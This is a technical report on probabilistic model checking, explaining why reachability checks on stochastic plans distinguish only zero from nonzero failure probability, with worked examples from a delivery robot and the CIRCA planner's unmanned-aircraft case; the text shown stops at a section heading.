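# Reachability checks on stochastic plans: why they separate only zero from nonzero probability of failure, and what replaces them

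## What does it mean to check that a plan is safe?

In computer science, a reachability check determines whether a system can ever enter a state that its designers want to rule out. Engineers run such checks on computer chips, vehicle controllers and robots' plans, and the answer is yes or no. But a system's behaviour often depends partly on chance, because wheels slip or sensors misread, and a "yes" can then mean anything from a one-in-a-billion accident to a near certainty. *Probabilistic Plan Verification through Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Musliner, 2002), which extends CIRCA, a planner for real-time control, explains that the check can distinguish only a zero probability of failure from a nonzero one.

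Other methods use the probabilities themselves, either to calculate the chance of failure or to compare it with a limit the designers chose beforehand. Computer scientists began researching these methods in the 1980s to prove that randomised algorithms were correct. In *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker describe how the methods have since spread to network protocols, airbags and robots.

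### A robot, a landing and a staircase

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from an office mail room to a lift. On the way it crosses a slippery landing with an open staircase. The robot can be in one of four *states*: in the mail room, on the landing, in the lift, or at the bottom of the stairs. A state must include everything that affects what happens next, so if a low battery weakened the robot's grip, the state would also have to include the battery level.

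An *action* is something the robot can do in a state. Here it can wait, drive at normal speed, or creep. The *environment model* lists what each action may lead to and how probably (the figures are illustrative):

| State | Action | What may happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Mail room | wait | mail room 1 |
| Mail room | drive | landing 0.9, mail room 0.1 |
| Landing | drive | lift 0.9, landing 0.08, stairs 0.02 |
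| Landing | creep | lift 0.5, landing 0.499, stairs 0.001 |

Once the robot is in the lift or down the stairs, it stays there. The stairs are the *failure state*, a state that the safety requirement forbids. Larger models usually have many failure states. People who train learned controllers practise on much the same problem in the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a toy world where a player must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole.

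A *plan*, often called a policy or a strategy in the literature, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. "Always drive" and "drive out of the mail room, then creep" are both plans. The rule need not be a table that a person can read. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020), the plan is a neural network that balances a pole. The chance there comes from faults in the machinery, which may cause an action to fail to happen or to "stick" and happen twice. For the robot, the chance comes from the floor. The definitions below are the same in both cases.

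### From a plan to a random process

The table gives the robot a choice of actions in the mail room and on the landing. The plan "always drive" removes the rows for waiting and creeping, so each state has a single set of probabilities for what comes next. The result is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each to the next. "Fixed" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the robot got there.

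A plan is safe or unsafe only in a given environment, so a checker examines the plan together with a model of that environment. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the verification program Storm, describes this combination as the chain that a policy induces. Any error in the model, such as the wrong slipperiness for the floor, carries over to the verdict.

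A *path* through the chain is a sequence of states in which every step has a probability above zero. *Policies Grow on Trees* (2024) defines the probability of a finite path as the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under "always drive", the path from mail room to landing to stairs has probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The total probability of ending up at the bottom of the stairs is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that arrive there.

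That sum is the *failure probability*, the chance that executing the plan reaches a failure state. It depends on the *time limit*, the number of steps within which a failure counts. With a limit of two steps, the robot can fall in only one way, and the failure probability is 1.8%. A limit of three steps adds two more paths to a fall. The robot may spend an extra step in the mail room (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0018) or on the landing (0.9 × 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.00144). These paths bring the total to about 2.12%.

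With no limit there are infinitely many paths, but the sum is still easy. The robot leaves the mail room sooner or later with probability 1. On the landing it falls at once, or after one wasted step, or after two, and so on:

0.02 × (1 + 0.08 + 0.08² + …) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.17%

The same sum for the plan that creeps on the landing gives 0.001 / 0.501, or about 0.2%.

The time limit matters a great deal for a machine that stays in service, though hardly at all for a single delivery, which is soon over. If the robot makes 100 separate deliveries, each with these odds, the chance of at least one fall is about 89% for the driving plan and about 18% for the creeping one. In a starker example from Younes and Musliner, a plan for an unmanned aircraft under threat from radar has a failure probability of exactly zero for any time limit below 120 time units, but that probability approaches 1 as the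 limit grows. A failure probability is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with a time limit or expressly covers the whole future.

### Chance, and choices without odds

The *support* of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with nonzero probability. The support is lift, landing and stairs whether the robot drives or creeps on the landing. The two plans therefore differ only in the probabilities of those states, although one plan is roughly ten times as dangerous as the other.

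Delays also have a support, which is the range of possible times. In the aircraft example, a hit can come only after the threat has lasted at least 120 time units, so short missions carry no risk.

Sometimes there are no weights. Suppose a cleaner mops the landing at hours that nobody records. The table above applies when the floor is wet. When the floor is dry, driving takes the robot to the lift with probability 0.92 and leaves it on the landing with probability 0.08, and the robot never slides. Whether the floor is wet is a case of *nondeterminism*, which means there are several possible outcomes with no probabilities attached. One could guess that the cleaner mops half the time, but the answer would be only as reliable as that guess.

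The usual solution is to imagine an *adversary* who makes every open choice, and to calculate the highest probability of failure that any adversary could cause. For the driving plan, the worst adversary mops before every step, which gives the 2.17% failure probability found earlier, while one who never mops gives zero. Whatever the real cleaner does, the probability of failure cannot exceed 2.17%. This bound is useful even if the cleaner isn't malicious. In computer security, though, the adversary is often a real attacker, and Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker describe models in which the open choices represent the attacker's possible moves.

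A *Markov decision process* is a Markov chain with some choices left to a planner or a worst-case adversary. The robot's table is one. Another is a children's game in the Storm tutorial, in which players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. A die decides most of what happens, and the players choose which fruit to take only when it shows a basket. The full game has about 22,500 states, and Volk and colleagues compute that the best possible play wins with probability 0.63.

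Who makes the open choices depends on what one wants to know. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) uses the example of a robot on a grid of six cells, one of them a hazard. In one cell, the action "east" works with probability 0.6 and leaves the robot in place with probability 0.4. If the aim is to find a good plan, the planner makes the choices, and the natural query is for the highest probability of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. If the aim is a guarantee, the query is whether the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8, however the choices are made.

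Once a plan is fixed, any remaining choices belong to the environment, and a safety check treats them as if an adversary made them.

### Can it fail, or does it fail too often?

The reachability question is whether the plan can reach a failure state. The threshold question is whether the failure probability is at most the *failure threshold*, the highest failure probability at which the designers still accept the plan. Industry uses such thresholds. Technical standards for safety-critical equipment are based on "safety integrity levels", which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in their 2025 survey.

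Here are three plans for the robot, with a threshold of 1% per delivery and no time limit:

| Plan | Can it reach the stairs? | Failure probability | At most 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive | yes | 2.17% | no |
| Drive, then creep | yes | 0.20% | yes |
| Wait in the mail room | no | 0 | yes |

The first two plans have the same entry in the reachability column. Only the third, which never delivers a parcel, has a "no". Someone who required a "no" would have to reject the creeping plan as well as the driving one. Whether that would be a mistake depends on what or whom a fall down the stairs could harm.

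A *qualitative check* determines only whether a probability is zero, above zero, or one. A *quantitative check* computes, bounds or tests its value. Katoen's lecture course *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (2018) classifies properties that require a probability to be "above 0" or "equal to 1" as qualitative, and those that compare it with a threshold strictly between 0 and 1 as quantitative. A reachability check on a stochastic plan is qualitative.

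The two kinds of check differ in whether the calculation uses the weights. The form of the answer doesn't distinguish them, because the threshold question also has a yes-or-no answer, and programs such as Storm can return either that answer or the probability itself, up to some precision. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also separates the two, covering the estimation of failure probabilities under sampling methods and reachability analysis under formal methods.

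### Proofs from a model that allows too much

The robot has four states, so we can list them. A real robot's position, speed and heading vary continuously, so we can't list its states. Reachability analysis of such systems means computing the set of all states the system can reach from any allowed starting state under any allowed disturbance. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) points out that for many kinds of system, no algorithm can determine in finitely many steps whether a given state is reachable.

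Engineers therefore usually work with an *over-approximation*, a simplified model that includes every behaviour of the real system and possibly some it cannot produce. If no behaviour in the model reaches a failure state, the real system cannot reach one either. This proves the system safe, however crude the simplification.

The reverse inference fails. A more careful robot crosses the landing along a line 80 centimetres from the top step. A slip moves it at most 30 centimetres, and it always returns to its line before moving on, so it never falls. But if the simplified model records only that the robot is "somewhere on the landing", its possible positions include a spot 10 centimetres from the edge, where a 30-centimetre slip would send it over. The check then reports that the stairs are reachable, although no real run ever gets there. ENS's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, an introduction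 to the theory behind such simplifications, calls this a *false alarm*, meaning that the simplified behaviour enters the forbidden zone but the real behaviour does not. A finer model that divided the landing into narrow strips could remove the alarm, but it would need more computation.

A model can also err in the other direction and leave out some real behaviours. A failure found in such an under-approximation is real, but finding none does not show that the omitted behaviours are safe.

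Over-approximation works for probabilities too. Bacci and Parker group the infinitely many states of their pole-balancing controllers into boxes and let a worst-case adversary decide which part of a box the system is in. The adversary has more freedom than the real system, so the computed failure probability is an upper bound on the true one. If the threshold is 1% and the bound is 0.8%, the plan passes. A bound of 3% is inconclusive, since the true figure might be 2.9% or 0.1%. A quantitative check can therefore also raise false alarms, even when the probabilities are known exactly, if the model groups states that behave differently.

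The next section proves that reachability ignores the size of probabilities, and the one after it describes the problems this caused for the CIRCA planner. The report then covers plans that do need a zero-or-nonzero answer, followed by the methods that use the probabilities: numerical computation, simulation with statistical tests, and proofs for systems with too many states to list. It then turns to two cases where those methods are harder to apply, learned neural policies and probabilities that are themselves uncertain. The last section assesses the evidence and discusses which checks suit which plans.

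## Why can reachability tell only zero from nonzero?

A Markov chain becomes an ordinary graph if one draws an arrow for every step whose probability is above zero and leaves the numbers off. A reachability check searches this graph for a route from the starting state to a failure state. One fact determines what the search can establish about the failure probability:

In a Markov chain with finitely or countably many states, the failure probability is above zero exactly when some finite path of positive-probability steps leads from the start to a failure state.

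"Countably many" means that one could number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended.

For the first half of the proof, suppose such a path exists. It has finitely many steps, each with a probability above zero, so the product of those probabilities is also above zero. Every run that begins with this path has failed, whatever happens afterwards, so the failure probability is at least that product. For the delivery robot that always drives, the path from mail room to landing to stairs alone makes the failure probability at least 0.018.

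Now suppose that no such path exists. Every failing run reaches failure after finitely many steps, so it begins with a finite sequence of states that ends in failure. Each of these sequences contains a step of probability zero, so the sequence also has probability zero. There are only countably many such sequences, so their probabilities add up to zero, and the probability of failure is zero. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) groups failing runs by their opening steps in the same way to show that the probability of reaching a failure state is well defined.

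The proof also works with a time limit of n steps if we consider only paths of at most n steps. In a chain with N states, a shortest path to failure never repeats a state, so it has at most N − 1 steps. Extending the time limit beyond N − 1 steps can raise the failure probability a great deal, but it cannot make a zero probability nonzero.

### Searching backwards from failure

To find all the states with a failure probability of zero, a program works backwards:

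1. Put the failure states in a set.
2. Add every state that has an arrow into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The states still outside the set are the ones from which the plan cannot fail. For "always drive", the set begins with the stairs, then gains the landing and then the mail room, but never the lift.

If the program stores a list of incoming arrows for each state, it needs to examine each arrow only once, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the chain, as Katoen (2009) points out for searches of this kind in *Qualitative Properties in Markov Chains*. The search is also exact. If the only route to failure has 400 steps of probability 0.1 each, the search still finds it, even though standard floating-point arithmetic rounds the failure probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ to zero. Programs that compute probabilities often run the search first for this reason, and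 Forejt and colleagues note that doing so can reduce rounding errors and save time.

### Two plans with one graph

Suppose a robot has to plug itself into a charger. An attempt can succeed, miss harmlessly so that the robot tries again, or break the connector. Here are two plans with illustrative figures:

| Plan | Succeeds | Retries | Breaks | Failure probability, no time limit | Can it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
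| A | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 | about 0.0011 | yes |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | about 0.89 | yes |

Each failure probability is a sum over all possible numbers of retries, as for the robot on the landing. Plan B is about 800 times as likely to fail as plan A, but the two plans have the same graph, with one arrow from "attempt" to "charged", one to "broken" and one back to "attempt".

A method that reads only the graph therefore gets the same input for both plans and must return the same result. Counting the routes to failure or measuring the shortest one would not help, because these numbers are also the same for A and B. If the designers accept a failure probability of up to 1%, a graph-only method must either accept both plans, which is wrong for B, or reject both, which is wrong for A.

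In a finite chain, a second backward search can also determine, using only the graph, whether failure is certain. The first search finds the "safe" states, from which failure is impossible. The second finds every state from which the plan can reach a safe state without failing first. If the starting state is in neither group, the plan fails with probability one. Katoen shows that the two searches together take time proportional to the size of the chain.

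So a graph can show whether the failure probability is zero, one, or something in between, but it cannot narrow down the third case at all. When a plan can reach both a failure state and a safe state, putting nearly all the probability on the arrows along a shortest route to failure brings the failure probability as close to one as we like. Putting it on a route to the safe state instead brings the failure probability as close to zero as we like. Shifting the weights gradually from the first arrangement to the second produces every value in between without changing the graph.

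### When some choices are open

In a Markov decision process, a state can have several sets of arrows, one for each action. The backward search needs only a small change, which depends on who chooses the action.

For a worst-case adversary, the search adds a state to the set if *some* action there has an arrow into the set. If the search finds a route, an adversary can make the failure probability positive by choosing the actions along it; otherwise, the probability is zero under every adversary. In the cleaner example, the adversary can choose to mop, and the wet floor has an arrow to the stairs, so the search adds the landing to the set and the result is "nonzero".

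For a planner who wants to avoid failure, a state joins the set only if *every* action has an arrow into it. On the landing, driving and creeping can both end on the stairs, so the landing joins. The mail room does not, because the robot can wait there forever. Forejt and colleagues give algorithms for both versions, and neither algorithm uses the size of any probability.

With infinitely many actions, the lowest failure probability can be zero as a limit even though no choice attains it. Suppose the robot can choose from an endless list of speeds, and crossing at speed number i fails with probability 1/2ⁱ. The planner can make the risk arbitrarily small, but every speed carries some risk. *Taming denumerable Markov decision processes with decisiveness* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) makes this point with an example of this kind. In the worst case, however, the highest failure probability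 is zero exactly when every way of making the choices gives zero, so a safety check against an adversary remains sound.

### When the graph has too many arrows

The theorem requires a graph with one arrow for each step of positive probability and no others. An over-approximation usually has extra arrows, and a route that uses them may be a false alarm, as with the careful robot whose model records only "somewhere on the landing".

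So a "reachable" result in an over-approximation does not prove that the failure probability is above zero. On such a model, the check separates only "proved zero" from "not proved zero". An engineer can sometimes prove that the probability is above zero by confirming that every step of a single route reported by the program has positive probability in the detailed model.

Some simplifications add no false routes. *When are Stochastic Transition Systems Tameable?* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2017) studies abstractions whose single steps have the same support as those of the original. This means that if one state in a group can move into another group with positive probability, every state in the first group can. Any route between groups in the simplified model therefore has positive probability in the original, because each next move is possible from every state in the current group.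 The group "somewhere on the landing" violates this condition, because a slip reaches the stairs from 10 centimetres away but not from 80.

### Infinite chains, where certainty depends on the numbers

The theorem holds even for chains with infinitely many states, though a search of an infinite graph may never finish. The rule for certain failure holds only for finite chains.

Suppose a depot's stock of a spare part rises by one each day with probability p and otherwise falls by one. The stock has no upper limit, and the plan fails if it reaches zero. If the depot starts with one part and p is 0.4 or 0.5, the stock eventually runs out with probability one. If p is 0.6, the stock tends to rise, and the probability that it ever runs out is 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. Starting with ten parts reduces that to about 1.7%. The graph is the same in every case, with one arrow up and one arrow down from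 each stock level above zero. Katoen uses this random walk to show students that graph analysis is not enough for infinite chains.

Changing p doesn't affect whether the probability of failure is above zero, as long as p stays below one. Ten bad days in a row would still have a positive probability, and they would empty a shelf of ten parts.

The phrase "probability one" can cause confusion because it occurs in two different questions about plans. A plan is safe with probability one if its failure probability is zero, and we can settle this by checking whether any route leads to failure, even in an infinite chain. But in an infinite chain, whether a plan reaches its goal with probability one can depend on the transition probabilities. A planner that certified arrival from the graph alone could be badly wrong about a plan that drifts away from its goal.

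A graph is not sufficient for the depot because the stock can rise forever while an empty shelf stays possible but becomes ever less likely. In the 2017 paper, Bertrand and colleagues build on a condition that rules this out. A chain is *decisive* if, with probability one, a run either reaches the target or enters a state from which the target is unreachable. All finite chains are decisive. In decisive chains, the "certain" question reduces to whether a probability is zero, so a graph is again sufficient.

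### Continuous time, where single paths have probability zero

The second half of the proof relies on countability, which models with continuous time lack. If a valve takes a random time between 0 and 2 seconds to close, any exact time, such as 1 second, has probability zero. Suppose a pipe bursts only if the valve closes at exactly 1 second. Then some run ends in failure, but the probability of failure is zero. If the pipe instead bursts whenever the valve takes between 1 and 1.1 seconds, each failing run still has probability zero, but together they have a positive probability.

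A check on such a model therefore has to look for a whole range of delays that leads to failure. Bertrand and colleagues explain that in countable models a zero probability means that no path exists, while in uncountable models one has to check whether a set of runs has positive probability. The check uses the support of each delay, from the earliest possible time to the latest, in place of the arrows.

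The check still does not use the weights. Suppose a vehicle begins to brake when a pedestrian appears at the kerb. The vehicle takes between 0 and 2 seconds to stop, the pedestrian steps out after between 1 and 10 seconds, and failure means the pedestrian steps out before the vehicle stops. The two delays are independent, and every time within each range is possible. Since the ranges overlap between 1 and 2 seconds, the failure probability is above zero. If both delays are spread evenly over their ranges, the failure probability is 1/36, or about 2.8%. If only one stop in a million takes longer than a second, the failure probability is at most one in a million. If stopping nearly always takes about 1.9 seconds and pedestrians nearly always step out after about 1.1, failure is almost certain. The check gives the same result in all three cases because the earliest and latest delays are the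 same. Only a change in those limits can alter the result. For example, if pedestrians never stepped out before 3 seconds, the failure probability would be zero in all three cases.

### From randomised programs to timed systems

Model checking, the automatic comparison of a system's model with a specification, dates from 1981. The first papers on probabilistic programs followed soon afterwards and asked whether a program has a property with probability one, as Katoen recounts in *The Probabilistic Model Checking Landscape*. If a program tosses coins and has finitely many states, the answer doesn't depend on the exact bias of the coin. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis, and separately Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson, then opened the way to calculating the probability itself for models that move in discrete steps.

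Timed systems were harder. The braking vehicle is a small example of a *generalised semi-Markov process*, in which several events are pending at once, each with its own random delay. The first event to occur changes the state, and events still pending keep the time they have already waited. Alur, Courcoubetis and Dill (1991) presented an algorithm for such processes in *Model-Checking for Probabilistic Real-Time Systems*. Their models can express, for example, that a response arrives 2 to 4 seconds after a request, with all times in that range equally likely.

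A configuration of such a process is a state together with the time each pending event has waited. These waiting times are real numbers, so there are uncountably many configurations. The algorithm replaces them with a finite graph of *regions*. Roughly, two configurations belong to the same region if they have the same state, their waiting times have the same whole-number parts, and the fractional parts come in the same order. For example, waiting times of 3.2 and 5.7 seconds fall in the same region as 3.4 and 5.5, but not 3.8 and 5.1.

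Movement between regions is not a Markov chain, because the probability of the next move depends on the exact waiting times as well as the region. Alur and colleagues acknowledged this, and said their most significant result was that the algorithm works anyway. Its answers are qualitative. Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, say earlier work on these processes checked only whether a property holds with probability one or with probability greater than zero.

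### What fixed delays break

*Fixed-delay Events in Generalized Semi-Markov Processes Revisited* (Brázdil, Krčál and colleagues, 2011) showed that part of the 1991 argument is false. The paper examined events that take a fixed amount of time, which are common in real systems. In its model of a protocol that keeps a computer's clock in step with a server's, the computer starts a new exchange exactly 90 time units after the last success and marks itself as unsynchronised after exactly 100.

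The 1991 paper and a 1992 follow-up by the same three researchers relied on two statements about the region graph. Both concern *bottom components*, which are groups of regions that can all reach one another and have no arrow leading out of the group:

- Almost every run ends up in a bottom component.
- Almost every run that enters a bottom component visits all its regions infinitely often.

Both statements are true of finite Markov chains. Brázdil and colleagues proved that both can fail for region graphs, using a model of a small production line. A producer finishes a packet exactly every time unit. Transport takes a random time, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a consumer then needs exactly one time unit per packet. After the first delivery, the consumer waits for a packet only when that packet's transport takes longer than all earlier ones. Whenever the consumer is waiting,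 a second random event, also with a delay between 0 and 1, may occur before the packet arrives and send the system into a state called Sink, which it never leaves.

In the region graph, Sink is always reachable and is the only bottom component, so the algorithms output probability one for reaching it. The true probability is lower, which refutes the first statement. New records for the longest transport become rarer over time, and each exceeds the last by less on average. Since no transport takes longer than one time unit, the consumer's waits for record-breaking transports total at most one time unit, however long the system runs. The system has infinitely many opportunities to enter Sink, but the probability of entering it shrinks so fast from one to the next that, with positive probability, the system never does.

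For the second statement, the researchers replaced Sink's loop with an arrow back to the start. This makes the whole region graph one bottom component, so according to the statement the system should visit Sink infinitely often. But each return has the same probability p, which is below one. The chance of at least n visits is therefore pⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so almost every run visits Sink only finitely often.

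The production line fails in the same way as the depot with the growing stock. Its region graph is finite, but each region contains infinitely many configurations, and a run can keep moving to configurations where reaching Sink is still possible but less and less likely. This requires two fixed delays that keep restarting, here the producer's and the consumer's, so that the gap between them can keep shrinking. Brázdil and colleagues prove that almost every run reaches a bottom component if at most one fixed-delay event can trigger itself again and there are no loops in which several fixed-delay events trigger one another.

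Even with unrestricted fixed delays, the failure probability is above zero if the region graph has a route to failure, and zero if it has none. This follows because all configurations in a region can move into the same regions with positive probability, which Brázdil and colleagues also prove. That condition keeps false routes out of a simplified model. The errors affect claims of certainty, such as a guarantee that a system will eventually recover or a message will eventually arrive.

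## What did the CIRCA planner's check throw away?

CIRCA (Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture), the planner behind Younes and Musliner's remark about zero and nonzero probabilities, began at the University of Michigan in the early 1990s. Its designers meant it for machines that must react by a deadline or suffer a catastrophe. In *CIRCA*, Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1993) divided the work between an AI subsystem, which searches for plans and can take an unpredictable amount of time, and a real-time subsystem, which runs the current plan on a fixed schedule.

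This division works only if the current plan can keep the machine safe no matter how long the planner takes to find the next one. CIRCA's designers therefore wanted plans that could never lead to failure, and they gave the planner a reachability check to find them.

### Safety by preemption

*World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995) demonstrates the check on a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt. The arm fails if it lets a part fall off the belt or doesn't press a button within 30 seconds of an emergency light coming on.

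CIRCA's model has three kinds of *transition*, or change from one state to another, and each has a minimum and a maximum delay:

| Transition | Example | Minimum delay | Maximum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | the emergency light comes on | zero | none |
| Temporal | an unanswered emergency ends in failure | above zero (here 30 seconds) | none |
| Action | the arm presses the button | fastest execution time | longest gap between checks, plus slowest execution time |

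A CIRCA plan is a repeating list of checks and responses, so an action's maximum delay includes the gap between checks. Suppose the plan checks the light every 20 seconds, and checking it and pressing the button take at most 4 seconds together. In the worst case, the light comes on just after a check begins, so the arm misses it and finishes responding about 24 seconds later.

One transition *preempts* another if its maximum delay is shorter than the other's minimum delay, so it always happens first. Here 24 is less than 30, so pressing the button preempts the failure.

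The planner deletes every preempted transition from its model. It then deletes any state that no remaining transition leads to, along with the transitions out of that state. If these deletions make the failure state unreachable, the plan is safe. The deletions also greatly reduce the planner's work. In one version of the robot problem, the planner examined only 330 of more than 5,100 possible states, and its finished plan could reach 158.

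If the arm is carrying a part when the light comes on, it has to halt and put the part down before it can press the button, while the 30 seconds keep running. CIRCA therefore subtracts each action's maximum delay from the time left. If halting can take up to 8 seconds, CIRCA allows the arm only 22 seconds in the next state.

### Why one possible event is enough

No action can preempt an event, because the event's minimum delay is zero. If an event leads straight to failure from any state the plan can reach, the check rejects the plan. It does so even if the machine spends only a hundredth of a second in that state and the event almost never happens.

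Younes and Musliner illustrate the problem with tennis at Wimbledon. Rain often delays a match and lightning very rarely strikes a player, but CIRCA's original model represents both in the same way, as events that can happen at any time from zero to infinity.

Suppose that lightning would destroy a machine, and that the wait for a strike is exponentially distributed with a mean of m hours. The chance of a strike within t hours is then 1 − e^(−t/m). If m is a million, a ten-hour mission fails with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. If m is one, it fails with a probability of 99.995%. The check rejects both plans because failure is possible in each. A designer could get the safer plan accepted by leaving lightning out of the model, but the proof would then no longer cover lightning.

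Musliner and colleagues left probabilities out on purpose. In their 1995 paper, they argue that a model for guarantees must include even very improbable transitions, "because in the worst case they just might occur". But they also saw a use for probabilities. When CIRCA could not guarantee all its safety goals, it could relax the task, for instance by slowing the conveyor belt, or treat some goals as "best effort", with no assurance. They suggested that likelihoods might help it choose which goals to treat as best effort.

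### Adding probabilities to the model

The probabilistic extension came out of a summer internship in 2001 at Honeywell Laboratories, where Musliner by then worked. Younes (2005) credits Musliner with the idea in *Verification and Planning for Stochastic Processes with Asynchronous Events*. Younes and Musliner's 2002 paper replaces the interval for each transition's delay with a probability distribution, which makes the model a generalised semi-Markov process, like the model of the braking vehicle with its two random delays.

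The old check could run unchanged on the new model, since the support of each distribution gives the minimum and maximum delays the check needs. But Younes and Musliner point out that this would waste all the new information about how the transitions behave.

They propose judging plans by a failure threshold and a time limit instead. A threshold of zero brings back the old rule. With a higher threshold, a plan can pass even if an event could cause immediate failure, as long as the event is rare enough or the plan seldom enters a state where it can happen.

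### The aircraft plan

Their main example is the unmanned aircraft threatened by radar. It flies its normal path until a threat appears. Under the plan, it then switches to an evasive path, stays there until the threat has passed, and returns to its normal path. In the table, Exp(m) is an exponential delay with mean m, and U(a, b) is a delay equally likely to take any value between a and b.

| Transition | Interval | Distribution | Clock starts |
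|---|---|---|---|
| Threat appears | 0 to ∞ | Exp(150) | on the normal path, with no threat |
| Evasion begins | 25 to 50 | U(25, 50) | when the threat appears |
| Threat passes | 50 to 100 | U(50, 100) | when evasion begins |
| Aircraft is hit | 120 to ∞ | 120 + Exp(50) | when the threat appears |
| Evasion ends | 25 to 50 | U(25, 50) | when the threat passes |

The clock for the hit keeps running when the aircraft changes path, like the 30 seconds in the robot's emergency. On the normal path this does no harm, because evasion begins within 50 time units and a hit takes at least 120. On the evasive path, though, as few as 70 units may remain before a hit becomes possible, while the threat may take 100 units to pass. Nothing preempts the hit, so the old check rejects the plan. (Under the 1995 rules the planner could not have relied on the threat passing at all, since a temporal transition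 might never happen.)

The rejection is correct in that the aircraft can be hit. Younes and Musliner's slides on the method show two simulated runs. In one, the threat appears after 44.1 time units, evasion begins 48.7 units later, and a hit destroys the aircraft after another 92.2, at time 185. In the other, evasion begins 45.8 units after the threat appears, and the threat passes 93.5 units later. The aircraft survives that run even though it spends 139.3 units under threat and a hit becomes possible after 120.

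### How likely is a hit?

The intervals show that a threat lasts between 75 and 150 time units. The distributions also let us calculate how often it lasts longer than 120.

Suppose evasion begins b units after the threat appears. The threat lasts longer than 120 units if it takes more than 120 − b units to pass once evasion has begun. The probability of that is (b − 20)/50, which is 0.1 for an aircraft that reacts as fast as possible (b = 25) and 0.6 for one that reacts as slowly as possible (b = 50). All values in between are equally likely, so the average is 0.35, and about a third of threats last long enough for a hit.

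Most of these threats still pass without one. If a threat lasts x units beyond 120, it produces a hit with probability 1 − e^(−x/50). For a given reaction time, we integrate over the possible values of x:

(1/50) ∫₀^(50u) (1 − e^(−x/50)) dx = u − 1 + e^(−u)

Averaging this over u from 0.1 to 0.6 gives the failure probability per threat:

0.35 − 1 + 2(e^(−0.1) − e^(−0.6)) ≈ 0.062

So each threat destroys the aircraft with a probability of about 6.2%.

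With a time limit of 200 units the probability is lower, because the threat may appear too late for a hit to count. Only the first threat matters here. Before a second threat could lead to a hit, the aircraft would need at least 25 + 50 + 25 units to get through the first one and return to its normal path, and then another 120, which makes 220. Let G(x) be the probability that a threat lasts longer than 120 + x units. It equals (17.5 − x)/50 for x up to 5, and (30 − x)²/2500 for x from 5 to 30. The failure probability is then

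∫₀³⁰ (1/50) e^(−x/50) · G(x) · (1 − e^(−(80 − x)/150)) dx ≈ 0.024

The first part of the integrand, (1/50) e^(−x/50), is the probability density for a hit due x units after the 120 mark. G(x) is the probability that the threat is still there, and the last part is the probability that it appeared early enough for the hit to come by time 200. The result is about 2.4%, less than half the 5% threshold that Younes and Musliner set for this plan, and their simulation-based test accepted the plan.

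### Three risks with the same intervals

If the random part of the hit's delay has a mean of 5,000 units instead of 50, a hit is still possible at any time from 120 units onwards, so every interval in the model stays the same. The next table also includes a much more dangerous version, with a mean of 1.

| Mean of the random part | Old check | Failure per threat | Failure within 200 units | Mean time to failure |
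|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | 33% | 13.5% | about 860 units |
| 50 | reject | 6.2% | 2.4% | about 4,790 units |
| 5,000 | reject | 0.07% | 0.03% | about 419,000 units |

With a threshold of 5% and a limit of 200 units, a check should reject the first plan and accept the other two. The first is about 500 times as likely as the last to end in a hit within the limit. A designer who relied on the old check would have to give up the last plan, even though it fails in fewer than 3 missions out of 10,000.

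### The time limit

Whether the original plan passes depends on the time limit. Its failure probability is zero below 120 units, reaches 2.4% at 200, and crosses the 5% threshold at about 330. The aircraft keeps meeting threats after that, each with the same 6.2% chance of destroying it, so the failure probability rises to about 88% within 10,000 units.

The plan with the 5,000-unit mean is also certain to end in a hit eventually, but its probability of failure within 10,000 units is about 2.4%, a level the original plan reaches within 200 units.

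Younes and Musliner assume that the application supplies a natural time limit, such as the length of a mission. CIRCA's original design needed no such limit, because a plan that had passed the check could run indefinitely without failing. The AI subsystem could therefore take as long as necessary to find the next plan. If a plan has a small probability of failure per threat, the risk keeps growing during that search, so a designer who accepts such plans has to limit how long each one runs.

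With a clock added, the old check could also have used a time limit to approve this plan for missions shorter than 120 units, but for any longer limit it would have reported only that a hit was possible.

### Where should the planner spend its effort?

When the check rejects a plan, it can show which transition leads to failure, which for the aircraft is the hit on the evasive path. It can't show which runs account for most of the risk. Slow reactions cause most of the losses here because, by the formula above, an aircraft that begins evasion after 25 units has a 0.5% chance of being hit, while one that takes 50 units has a 15% chance.

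An engineer who knew this might work on the slowest reactions first. Suppose the aircraft took 25 to 35 units to begin evasion instead of 25 to 50. The failure probability per threat would fall from 6.2% to 2.0%. The old check would still reject the plan, because evasion could begin as late as 35 units, which leaves 85 before a possible hit at 120, and the threat can take 100 to pass. To satisfy the check, the aircraft would always have to begin evasion within 20 units. A planner guided only by the check would treat the faster plan as no better than the original.

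Younes and Musliner suggest counting how often simulated runs visit each state and focusing the planner on the most visited states. In his 2005 thesis, Younes extends this by using the simulated runs to guide repairs to a plan.

### Two earlier attempts to use probabilities

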